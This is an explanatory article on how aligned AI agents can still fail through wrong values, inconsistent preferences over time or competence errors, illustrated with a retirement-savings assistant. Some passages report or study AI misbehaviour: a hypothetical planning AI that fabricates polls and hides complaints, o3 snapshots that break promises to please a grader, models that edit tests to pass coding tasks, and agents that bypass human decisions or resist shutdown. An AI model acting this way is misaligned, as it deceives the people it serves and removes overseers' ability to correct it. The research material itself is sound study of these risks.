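# Failure modes of aligned agents: value misspecification, intertemporal preference conflict and competence errors

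## What an aligned agent is, and three ways it can still fail

In artificial intelligence, as in economics, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many agents act for a person or group, called the principal. A lawyer acts for a client, a fund manager for savers, and a software assistant for the person who installed it. AI alignment researchers study how to build artificial agents that serve their principals. Much of this research concerns agents that would work against their principals, but an agent that sincerely tries to do what its principal wants can also do harm.

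An aligned agent can still fail in at least three ways. It may be wrong about what the principal values, which is a value error. Its preferences about the same choice may conflict at different times, with no new information to explain the change, which is a time conflict. Or it may have the right goal and pursue it badly, through a false belief, a poor plan or a slip in execution, which is a competence error. No single author proposed this division. Work on value errors comes mostly from AI alignment and work on time conflict mostly from behavioural economics, while philosophers of action have long asked what it is to try and fail. People fail in all three ways, and many of the clearest examples are human.

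### Trying to do what the principal wants

The most useful definition of an aligned agent here comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls an AI (A) aligned with its human operator (H) when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". By this definition, an aligned agent can still fail to do what H wants.

Christiano compares an aligned agent to a human assistant who is doing their best for H. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction. They may know too little about the world to see that an action has a bad side effect, or too little about H to see that H would mind a side effect they did foresee. They may even try to build an aligned AI and accidentally build an unaligned one. These mistakes make them a worse assistant but not a less aligned one, because "aligned" describes their motives, not their knowledge or ability. In a 2021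 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano restated the definition under a more specific name, "intent alignment", which many researchers now use.

Christiano concedes that the definition is loose. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, because a system's motives may differ from the objective its designers used to train it. Natural selection, for example, optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that people are trying to maximise the number of their descendants. "What H wants" is even more problematic, and Christiano considers clarifying it part of the alignment problem. It may also make no sense to ask whether a system is aligned with H if the system is too limited to recognise H or communicate with H.

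Other writers call an AI "aligned" if it produces good results. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AI alignment* (2015) describes the field as research on how to develop advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". On that usage, a well-meaning machine that causes a disaster is an alignment failure. Yudkowsky defends this broad usage by arguing that designers of advanced AI should not treat good outcomes as an extra, just as engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up.

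In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Evan Hubinger (2020) calls an agent "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that humans would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. An agent is "intent aligned" if it would be impact aligned when pursuing its objective without ever making a mistake. To be impact aligned, an intent-aligned agent also needs what Hubinger calls capability robustness, the ability to pursue its objective well even in situations unlike those it met in training. A reviewer of the post doubted that this is enough, because a well-meaning AI researcher could unwittingly build a dangerous system, and it is hard to say in what sense that researcher lacks capability robustness.

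An agent's results are a poor test of its motives. The philosophical literature on alignment gives the example of a rudimentary chess program that loses to mediocre opponents, although its programmer wants it to play well. Nobody would infer that the program had some other goal. It is trying to win, insofar as a chess program tries to do anything, but it isn't good enough. Good results are also weak evidence of motive, because a system inside a very secure box may cause no trouble regardless of its goals. Christiano doesn't count such containment as part of alignment.

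An aligned agent can also cause harm by serving its principal well, if the principal wants something harmful. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning future AI agents with broad competence, would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse even if it were aligned, because some humans would direct it to terrible ends. In such a case, the agent has made no error. The three errors cover only the harm that an aligned agent does by falling short of what its principal wants.

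### How an aligned agent can have the wrong values

An agent can be trying to do what its principal wants and still have the wrong values, because Christiano's definition of alignment uses what philosophers call the *de dicto* reading of "what the principal wants", rather than the *de re* reading. Suppose an assistant goes out to buy apples for its principal, H, because it thinks H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), the assistant is not trying to do what H wants, because the particular thing it is attempting is to buy apples, and H does not want that. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), the assistant is trying to do what H wants, because "what H wants" is the description under which it acts, even though it is mistaken about what that is.

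An aligned agent has the right standing aim, which is to do whatever the principal wants. It also has a working goal, such as buying apples, which it forms from its beliefs about the principal. A value error is a fault in the working goal, in which the agent pursues something other than what the principal values. The error is value misspecification when it comes from the objective that somebody stated for the agent. An agent can also form a wrong working goal by misreading a principal who has been clear.

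*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalizes this arrangement as a game between a human (the principal) and a robot (the agent). Both players receive the same reward at every step, which depends on the state of the world, what each player does and a parameter, θ, that encodes what the human cares about. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. Since the reward depends on θ, the robot gains by learning what the human cares about and the human gains by teaching it, so no designer has to add learning or teaching as a further goal. The robot may still act on a badly mistaken estimate of θ for a long time, even though its objective is the same as the human's throughout.

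This suggests testing the assistant by telling it that H wants oranges. An aligned assistant will change its shopping list, because it is trying to do what H wants. If it keeps buying apples, or hides the receipts, it was only ever trying to get apples. An agent that would reject correction about its principal's wishes is therefore not aligned under this definition, however pleasant its behaviour has been.

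*Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 paper, points out that an AI learns a desired goal better if it does not resist training, but that many partly learned goals give it a reason to resist. For example, an agent that simply wants apples has a reason to avoid an update that would make it want oranges, because it would then get fewer apples. The paper calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes that people request through designated channels.

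An agent can be benevolent without being aligned. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a hypothetical AI system that helps to plan a new city. The system settles on one layout for every neighbourhood, knowing that most people would dislike it but believing they would agree "if they knew better". It persuades the planners to adopt the layout, fabricates polls in its favour and hides the complaints. The system believes it is acting in people's interest, but it is not aligned, because it has stopped treating what they say as evidence about what they want.

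An aligned agent can be open to correction without asking about everything. As Christiano describes it, the agent decides whether to ask H about apples and oranges by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be. It can misjudge this too. If it fails to see that H would welcome an interruption, it may not ask a question that would have corrected its working goal.

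### The parts of an agent

To say where each error sits, one needs some account of what an agent is made of. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use a standard model with four parts. The agent has a utility function *u*, which scores each moment between 0 and 1 in the light of everything that has happened so far. It has beliefs, which take the history to date and a proposed action and return probabilities for what the agent will observe next. It has a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a benefit shrinks in importance for each step of delay. And it has a policy, a procedure that picks an action for any history. A perfectly rational agent follows the policy with the highest expected discounted total:

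$$V_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t + \gamma u_{t+1} + \gamma^2 u_{t+2} + \cdots\right]$$

The expectation runs over the futures that the agent's beliefs make probable, given the policy it will follow.

Tětek and colleagues then study agents with a flaw in one or more of these parts: a utility function that differs slightly from the human one, inaccurate beliefs about the environment, the wrong discount factor, or a tendency to choose slightly suboptimal actions. Three of these are easy to classify. A wrong utility function is a value error, because *u* represents the agent's working goal. Inaccurate beliefs and suboptimal choices are competence errors.

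A wrong discount factor is a value error, although it looks like a time conflict because it has to do with time. How much a person cares about later benefits, compared with earlier ones, is part of what that person values. Suppose an assistant takes 8% off the weight of a benefit for each year of delay, on behalf of a client who would take off 3%. The assistant then gives a benefit thirty years away about 8% of the weight of an immediate one, when it should give it about 40%. It will neglect the client's old age, but it will do so consistently, and will never want to overturn one of its own plans merely because the date has changed.

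A benefit of size *a* that arrives after *j* steps is worth γ<sup>j</sup>*a* today, and a benefit of size *b* that arrives *d* steps after the first is worth γ<sup>j+d</sup>*b*. The ratio of the second value to the first is γ<sup>d</sup>*b*/*a*, which doesn't depend on *j*. As the two dates draw nearer, both values grow in the same proportion, so the agent still prefers whichever benefit it preferred at the start. This holds for any constant γ, whether or not it is the correct one.

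It does not hold for every way of discounting. A discount function sets how much a benefit counts according to how far off it is; with a constant factor, the function is γ<sup>k</sup> for a delay of *k* steps. If the function falls steeply between now and next month but gently between one distant month and the next, *j* no longer cancels. The agent can then prefer the larger, later benefit while both are far away, but switch to the smaller one when it comes within reach. Only a reversal of this kind is a time conflict. Tětek and colleagues note that, among rules that depend only on delay, only discounting by a constant factor keeps preferences consistent over time. They assume it throughout, so discounting never causes a time conflict in the agents they study. The same conflict could also arise if an agent's utility function changed from month to month without the agent learning anything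 in between. This could happen to some of their agents, which can modify themselves. An agent that does not always choose the best action may turn itself into one that serves its original goals less well.

But people sometimes use discounting to stand in for uncertainty. If the assistant discounts the client's old age because it underestimates her chance of reaching it, it has made a competence error, because its belief about the world is wrong.

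### An assistant that manages retirement savings

Suppose a 35-year-old client entrusts her savings to an AI assistant. She has $100,000 invested and can spare another $500 a month. She wants to retire comfortably at 65 and to help her daughter buy a home well before then. The assistant is aligned, meaning it is trying to do what she wants.

In the first version of the story, the assistant's working goal is to make the balance at 65 as large as possible. It does this well, moving everything into an account with excellent returns and a heavy penalty for early withdrawals. When the daughter finds a flat, the client can't withdraw the money without paying that penalty. The assistant's beliefs about funds and penalties were all true, but it was wrong about what the client valued. If the sign-up form asked only for a target at retirement, the error came from the stated objective and is a case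 of value misspecification. If the client talked about her daughter at length and the assistant misjudged how much this mattered to her, the value error has another source. Either way, the assistant will change its strategy once the client explains, though it cannot undo the penalty.

Suppose the assistant now has the right working goal but gives everything beyond the current month only 0.7 of the weight of the present. Each month it decides whether to move 500 dollars out of the client's current account. It counts the spending she gives up as a cost of 500 and the later benefits as worth 600. In January, it weighs February's transfer as a cost of 350 against a benefit of 420, so it plans to save. In February, the cost counts in full, so it compares 500 with 420, leaves the money where it is and plans to make the transfer in March. It repeats this every month and never saves. This is a time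 conflict, and the extra weight on the present that causes it is called present bias. If the client had lost her job in February, the assistant would have had a good reason to drop the plan, and there would have been no time conflict.

A third assistant knows about the daughter and makes every transfer on time, but it leaves the client's money in an expensive fund when a cheaper one holds the same investments. Suppose the original 100,000 dollars grows at 5% a year before fees. With a 1.5% annual fee, it grows at 3.5% and reaches about 281,000 dollars after thirty years. With a 0.2% fee, it grows at 4.8% and reaches about 408,000. The mistake costs the client about 127,000 dollars. It is a competence error whether the assistant used an out-of-date list of funds, never thought to compare fees, or found the cheaper fund but placed the order incorrectly.

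The client may notice only that she has less money than she needs, and the assistant's behaviour does not always show which kind of error caused the shortfall, though the right repair depends heavily on it. A better list of funds will not help if the assistant keeps postponing the transfer, and neither will an automatic transfer on the first of the month if it has never understood about the daughter.

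### How the division compares with others

Christiano's definition suggests a simpler split into two tasks, which commenters on the post called motivation and competence. Motivation means building an AI that is trying to do what people want, and competence means making it good enough to succeed. Under this split, an aligned agent has the right motivation by definition. Its value errors and competence errors are both failures of competence, because being wrong about the client's wishes is a lack of knowledge.

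These two kinds of error are still worth separating because greater ability affects them differently. Christiano's own list of an assistant's errors distinguishes ignorance of the world from ignorance of the principal. An assistant may not know that an action has a side effect, or may not know that the side effect is bad. An assistant that searches more thoroughly finds the cheaper fund, but if it wants only the largest balance at 65, it also finds an account with higher returns and stiffer penalties. Greater ability might also help the assistant understand its client, but only if the assistant uses it to work out what she wants.

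Christiano argues for the two-way split on the grounds that a broader definition of alignment, though defensible, would include many problems that are less urgent than getting the motives right and that probably need quite different techniques. Some commenters disagreed, and thought that understanding what people value and protecting those values from manipulation were as urgent as anything on the motivation side. The three-way division does not depend on who is right about the urgency.

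The main drawback of a two-way split is that time conflict doesn't clearly fit either half. At the moment of choice, the postponing assistant prefers not to make the transfer, which sounds like a problem of motivation. But month after month it also fails to carry out a plan that it made for the client's sake and still endorses for next month, which sounds more like incompetence.

Shah and colleagues draw the line differently. They sort the risks from AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, the last being harms that arise from the interaction of many parties with no single one at fault. Misalignment occurs when an AI system "knowingly" causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when it causes harm without knowing. They define "knowingly" very broadly. A system counts as knowing if the reason for the harmful output is present somewhere in the system or its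 training process, so that the system could in principle predict the output. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, to pick out the reason, even if the system can't put it into words.

An extrinsic reason for a mistake lies in the AI's surroundings. Their example is an AI that makes a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral but hasn't mentioned it. They also count it as a mistake when an AI running a power grid overloads a line and burns it out because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, and when an AI system missed the sarcasm in online advice and suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. They add that the harm must follow from a fairly short sequence of outputs, to separate mistakes from structural risks.

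Their boundary therefore does not run between motive and ability. Misalignment, for them, takes in flawed beliefs as well as flawed goals, including a bias that the system absorbed in training and the sincere conviction that some harmful action is good. A loan-approval system with a statistical bias against a minority group is misaligned on this account, even if nothing in it resembles a motive. Here is how the three schemes would sort some failures of the savings assistant, on the assumption that it would change course when told:

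| What went wrong | Value, time or competence | Motivation or competence | Misalignment or mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded only the balance at 65 | Value error | Competence | Misalignment |
| The client never mentioned her daughter | Value error | Competence | Mistake |
| The assistant puts off each month's transfer | Time conflict | Unclear | Misalignment, if training produced the habit |
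| The cheaper fund was missing from its data | Competence error | Competence | Mistake |
| Training gave it a bias towards familiar funds | Competence error | Competence | Misalignment |

Shah and colleagues chose their categories to group risks that call for similar countermeasures, and they say that the groups overlap and leave gaps. The distinction makes sense for that purpose, because a developer can hope to find the cause of a harm by examining the system if the cause is inside it, but someone also has to examine the surroundings if the cause is there. They set mistakes aside for most of the paper because, they argue, ordinary safety engineering already handles them well and they are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to do severe harm.

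They list several remedies, chiefly making AI systems more capable, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information. Developers can also keep AI out of situations where a few wrong actions would be catastrophic, release it in stages, raising the stakes as testers find and fix faults, and use "shields", separate checks that verify an action is safe before the system carries it out. An AI system for cooling data centres used a shield, among other measures, to stay within safe operating limits. A shield for the savings assistant might block any fund with an annual fee above 0.5%, which would have saved the client most of her 127,000 dollars. It would still have allowed the account with the withdrawal penalty, because it, too, had no information about the daughter.

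## Errors in what the agent values

The savings assistant that locked up its client's money went wrong by pursuing only one of the things she wanted, a large balance at 65. An agent can also acquire the wrong values by treating a means to the principal's goal as the goal itself, or by drawing the wrong lesson from consistently correct feedback. These errors often look small, and researchers disagree about how much harm a small one can do.

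### An objective that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a human who cares about several attributes of the world. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so at some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The human gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step, raising the proxy as far as resources allow. It gives the omitted attributes no weight, positive or negative.

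Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is the sum of the four, and limits on attention and screen space require that A² + B² + C² + D² be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designers settle on A + B as the proxy. Suppose that the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, that none can fall below zero, and that the system raises A and B together:

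| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, increasing the proxy also increases true utility, which reaches 20, the highest level the constraint allows. After that, each gain in the proxy reduces true utility. The last step uses up all the remaining diversity and well-being to add 0.14 to the proxy.

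Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If one were above that level, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

An attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster, but their main theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, meaning that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. The condition holds if and only if, for every proxy that omits an attribute and every level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility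 down to that level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This result does not depend on how the robot optimises.

Diminishing returns are the most familiar way to meet the condition. The condition holds if utility and resource use are each a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources never rises as an attribute grows and eventually shrinks to zero.

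In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. To show that it is too weak, he considers a world with only two valuable features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), where 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> can be at most 20 and neither can go below zero. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss if the world started with 3 of each (a total of 6) but a small gain if it started with 2 of each (a total of 4). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition holds in both cases, because their theorem covers only what would happen if beauty could fall much further. The condition is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function that sets a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can fail even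 when there is such a limit.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible world with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. Actual Balance holds for the world that starts with 3 of each feature and fails for the one that starts with 2. It seems the more useful test, because a principal can often tell whether it holds. The savings client only has to judge whether any balance at 65 would make up for having no money she can access before then. But Neth's result, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, describes where the process ends, not how long it takes.

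### Means mistaken for ends

An objective can also include something that doesn't belong in it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case a healthier ice cream would serve her better. If she eats them for her health but the assistant concludes that she enjoys them, it has mistaken an instrumental goal, which she pursues for the sake of something else, for a terminal goal, which she values in itself.

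This might seem harmless, since the assistant would at least be pursuing things that people find useful. Marklund and colleagues answer with an example in which an agent moves between three states. In the first, it earns nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. Success takes it to a middle state, which costs 1. From there it can move on to the goal, which earns a large reward *M*, and then back to the first state. It can also stay in the middle state for as long as it likes. The best policy is always to keep moving, which earns an average reward per step of

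$$r_* = \frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

Suppose the goal is worth 100 and ε is 1%. A full cycle then takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer scores the middle state at +1 instead of −1, an error of only 2 points, because passing through it is a sign of progress. By the designer's scores, an agent that keeps moving earns 101 every 102 steps, or about 0.99 per step, while one that stays in the middle state earns 1 per step. The optimal policy under these scores is therefore to go to the middle state and stay there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst any policy can do.

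Marklund and colleagues describe this kind of error as a mixture of two quantities. One is the state's reward, *r*. The other is its value, *V*<sub>*</sub>, which measures how much more than the average an agent can expect to earn from that state onwards if it acts optimally. A proxy conflates the two to degree β if, apart from a change of scale, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

They prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the optimal policy for the proxy does as badly as possible once *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. With a goal worth 100 and an ε of 1%, a β of 3% is enough for this to happen.

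Designers often reward progress on purpose, because an agent learns slowly if it earns nothing until the end. This is a case of value misspecification, but the same error can arise when nobody has written down an objective. In a common method of reward learning, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and an algorithm looks for the reward function that best explains their choices. The algorithm assumes that people prefer the clip that contains more reward, but people also care about where a clip is heading. Marklund and colleagues study the case where the clips are single steps from the same starting point, the comparisons link all the states together and the data are unlimited. If people judge clips partly by where they lead, the learned reward function is exactly *V*<sub>*</sub> plus a constant, so it treats means entirely as ends. With longer clips, the algorithm learns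 a mixture of means and ends.

Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a reward function learned from human feedback. The player must climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agents climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They could do this indefinitely, whereas they could collect the key only once.

Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some useful but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. One of their hypothetical cases is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system that learned its objective from transcripts of these sessions might come to value the one-minute successes. Because a cured patient would stop providing them, it could keep the patient at one minute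 indefinitely. The company would presumably notice and fix this, but the system might then settle on some other intermediate step. It is unclear how often this would happen, because the theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues concede that real reward functions are unlikely to fit their definition exactly.

### The wrong goal from a correct signal

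An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its designers reward exactly what they want. In the standard example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a simple platform game, rewarding it for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues recount in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). When Langosco's team moved the coin, the agent often ran past it.

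Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The designers rewarded what they wanted, which was for the agent to get the coin. But running to the right earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal over the other. Højmark and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a system for detecting pneumonia learned to identify the hospital that had taken an X-ray instead of signs of the disease.

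An aligned agent can make this mistake when it infers what its principal wants from her past choices. Suppose the savings client has approved every low-fee fund the assistant has suggested, all of which happened to hold American shares. The assistant may conclude that she wants American shares rather than low fees. Its suggestions will still suit her until it finds a cheaper European fund and fails to mention it. Unlike the game-playing agent, it will revise its conclusion if she explains what she wants.

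### Whether models side with their graders

A similar ambiguity arises when language models are trained with reinforcement learning. An automated grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that does what they want behaves identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards. The Apollo Research and OpenAI researchers who recount the coin example call the second disposition reward-seeking. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), tests for it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

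The researchers try to make a model believe a claim by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and meeting transcripts, all written as if the claim were true. Stating the claim in a prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one transcript, a model chose what users preferred over what the grader preferred, reasoning that graders would reward that choice.

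If a model were taught only what the grader prefers, its behaviour would also be hard to interpret. A model that adopts a code style after learning that the grader likes it may only have inferred that users like it too. The documents therefore give the grader and another party opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones, and a second copy learns the reverse. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows.

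Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each snapshot, covering three harmless choices of coding style and every pairing among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. The trend was strong in some tests but weak or mixed in others.

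They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it could not complete its task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that demanded honesty, or the reverse:

| Snapshot | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
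|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty was advantageous, but far less honest when it believed the opposite. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

The researchers checked the method on models whose dispositions they already knew. They trained three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please, though on three other sets of tasks the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks by editing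 the tests. In one version of gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model towards what its grader rewards, but it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. The extra documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. A model that knows its developers want honesty, and lies because the grader will reward it, is not aligned in Christiano's sense because it is not trying to do what they want, and telling it more about their wishes would not help.

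### How much harm a small error can do

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile, meaning that a powerful agent optimising the world for a slightly altered version of it could produce a world that is worthless by the original standard. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into a set of theorems in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their model, researchers train an agent until its values pass some test of closeness to human values, then let it optimise the world. As the agent's power grows without limit, the world ends up, with near certainty, in states that the agent rates at or near its maximum. They call the agent's values catastrophic if this drives expected human value to its lowest possible level for any starting conditions and any form of optimisation. They then ask which tests a catastrophic set of values could pass.

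The first version of the model has a finite number of possible states, each scored between 0 and 1, and the test limits the share of states on which the agent and the humans disagree. If humans rate no state as a perfect 1, a catastrophic set of values can pass unless the test allows no disagreement at all. For example, a railway junction with two switches has four possible settings. Humans score them 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains collide. An agent that agrees about the first three but gives the collision a 1 is wrong about only one setting in four, yet it will choose the collision. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and an error about one of them is still enough to cause a collision. The test can be more lenient if humans rate some states as perfect, because catastrophic values must then be wrong about all of those and at least one other.

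In the second version, the states form a continuous space, and both sets of values vary smoothly over it and range from 0 to 1. The test allows small disagreements everywhere and large ones only rarely. Catastrophic values can pass it however strict it is. Cross and colleagues construct them by starting with human values and adding a spike at the state that humans consider worst, so that the agent considers that state best. The spike can be so thin that random testing almost never lands on it. If the test ruled out large disagreements altogether, the spike would fail it, and the agent's loss would have a limit.

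The third version responds to Neth's point that a proxy can count everything that matters and still weigh it wrongly. The agent cares about every attribute that humans care about, always wants more of each, and differs from them only in how it trades one against another. Because the available combinations are bounded, the agent will end up on the frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls, but it may end up at the point there that humans like least. A restaurant agent that values both serving many meals and satisfying customers might serve as many meals as possible and satisfy no one. The worst possible state can lie on the frontier only if the set of possibilities has an unusual shape, so total catastrophe is much harder to produce in this version.

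These results show that catastrophic values can exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the thin spike as "not particularly natural". To estimate the danger, they would need the probability that training produces each set of values, which their model does not include. The results also concern the limit of unbounded optimisation. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) separates a claim about that limit from the question of how much optimisation it would take to cause harm. The theorems do not answer the second question, which is the one that matters for any actual system.

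Milder optimisation is therefore a natural response. A quantilizer, one of the alternatives that Cross and colleagues recommend, ranks a range of actions that people consider broadly safe and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. If one in a million of the actions in the original range is disastrous, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it, even if it ranks that action first, whereas a maximiser with the same values would choose it every time.

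*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes this approach as appealing but questions where the trusted range of actions would come from and how anyone would settle on an acceptable level of risk. Choosing from a smaller top fraction of those actions seems to improve performance but also raises the danger, possibly until a sudden failure. For instance, if one action in a million is disastrous, narrowing the choice from the top 1% to the top 0.001% raises the upper limit on the risk from one in 10,000 to one in ten. Commercial pressure would push operators to narrow the choice.

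### Keeping the objective open to correction

People can also correct an agent as it goes along, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works under some conditions but not in the worst case. If the agent might destroy a great deal of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy, the human's safest choice is to turn it off at once. They therefore assume an efficient agent, which gives up an omitted attribute only to get more of what is in the proxy. The human can then increase true utility by always building the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. For a small enough change in the world, any gain in this proxy is also a gain in true utility, so the human must update the proxy before the change becomes too large.

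In the content example, an attribute at level *s* adds utility at a rate of 1/(2*s*) per unit of resources. The initial rate is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to choose the first two. All four rates are equal when every attribute reaches 5, and the designers should stop there. If the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are at 6, the other two attributes fall to about 3.7, where they would add more utility per unit of resources than the first two.

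Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that can hold fixed every attribute the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a true gain. If the human also keeps updating the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that matter most and least, the process converges on the best possible state.

Neth objects that these methods require knowledge people lack, which is why they used a proxy in the first place. To know which attributes matter most at each moment, the human must be able to measure all of them and know how much each contributes to true utility. Holding the omitted attributes fixed is no easier, because it is hard to keep something constant without measuring it. Neth's more modest alternative, "chill optimization", assumes only that people can tell whether things are getting better or worse. They let the agent pursue the best proxy they can think of, stop it when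 things get worse, and try again with a better one. This may never reach the best outcome, and things may deteriorate from the first step, but it prevents a long decline. It would have done little for the savings client, whose money was already subject to the penalty when she noticed something was wrong. The method also assumes that the agent will let people stop it.

An agent that is unsure of its objective has a reason to let them. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether it may act. The action has some utility *U* for the human, which the robot does not know, and switching off has a utility of 0. If the human knows *U* and allows the action only when it is positive, waiting is at least as good for the robot as anything else it could do:

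$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Suppose the savings assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the locked account is worth +10 to its client and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If it opens the account without asking, the expected benefit is 2. If it lets her decide, the expected benefit is 6, because she knows which case is true and will refuse in the bad one.

The gain from letting her decide disappears as the assistant grows more confident. Suppose it is 95% sure that the account is good for her and believes that she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. The expected benefit is then 9 if it opens the account now and 8.5 if it lets her decide. An aligned assistant with these beliefs would open the account without letting her decide, because it expects that to be better for her.

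That would be reasonable if its confidence were justified, but Ryan Carey argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that it may not be. Carey constructs cases in which programmers make a mistake in the set of reward functions that the agent considers possible, and the agent loses its incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the savings assistant's programmers never allowed for a client needing her money early, no protest from her can make the assistant consider it, and it will look for another explanation, most likely that she is confused. Uncertainty about the objective protects the principal only if the true objective is among those the agent considers possible, and a programmer who forgot to include something in the objective may well forget to include it in that set too. Carey concludes that an agent's obedience to a shutdown command should depend on weaker assumptions,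 such as the correctness of one small, verified component.

The simplest remedy is for the agent to ask. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) points out that King Midas's wish for everything he touched to turn to gold could have ended well if the genie had asked "are you really sure? even food?" Asking as the need arises is easier than specifying a complete objective in advance, which Van Roy considers impractical in complex settings.

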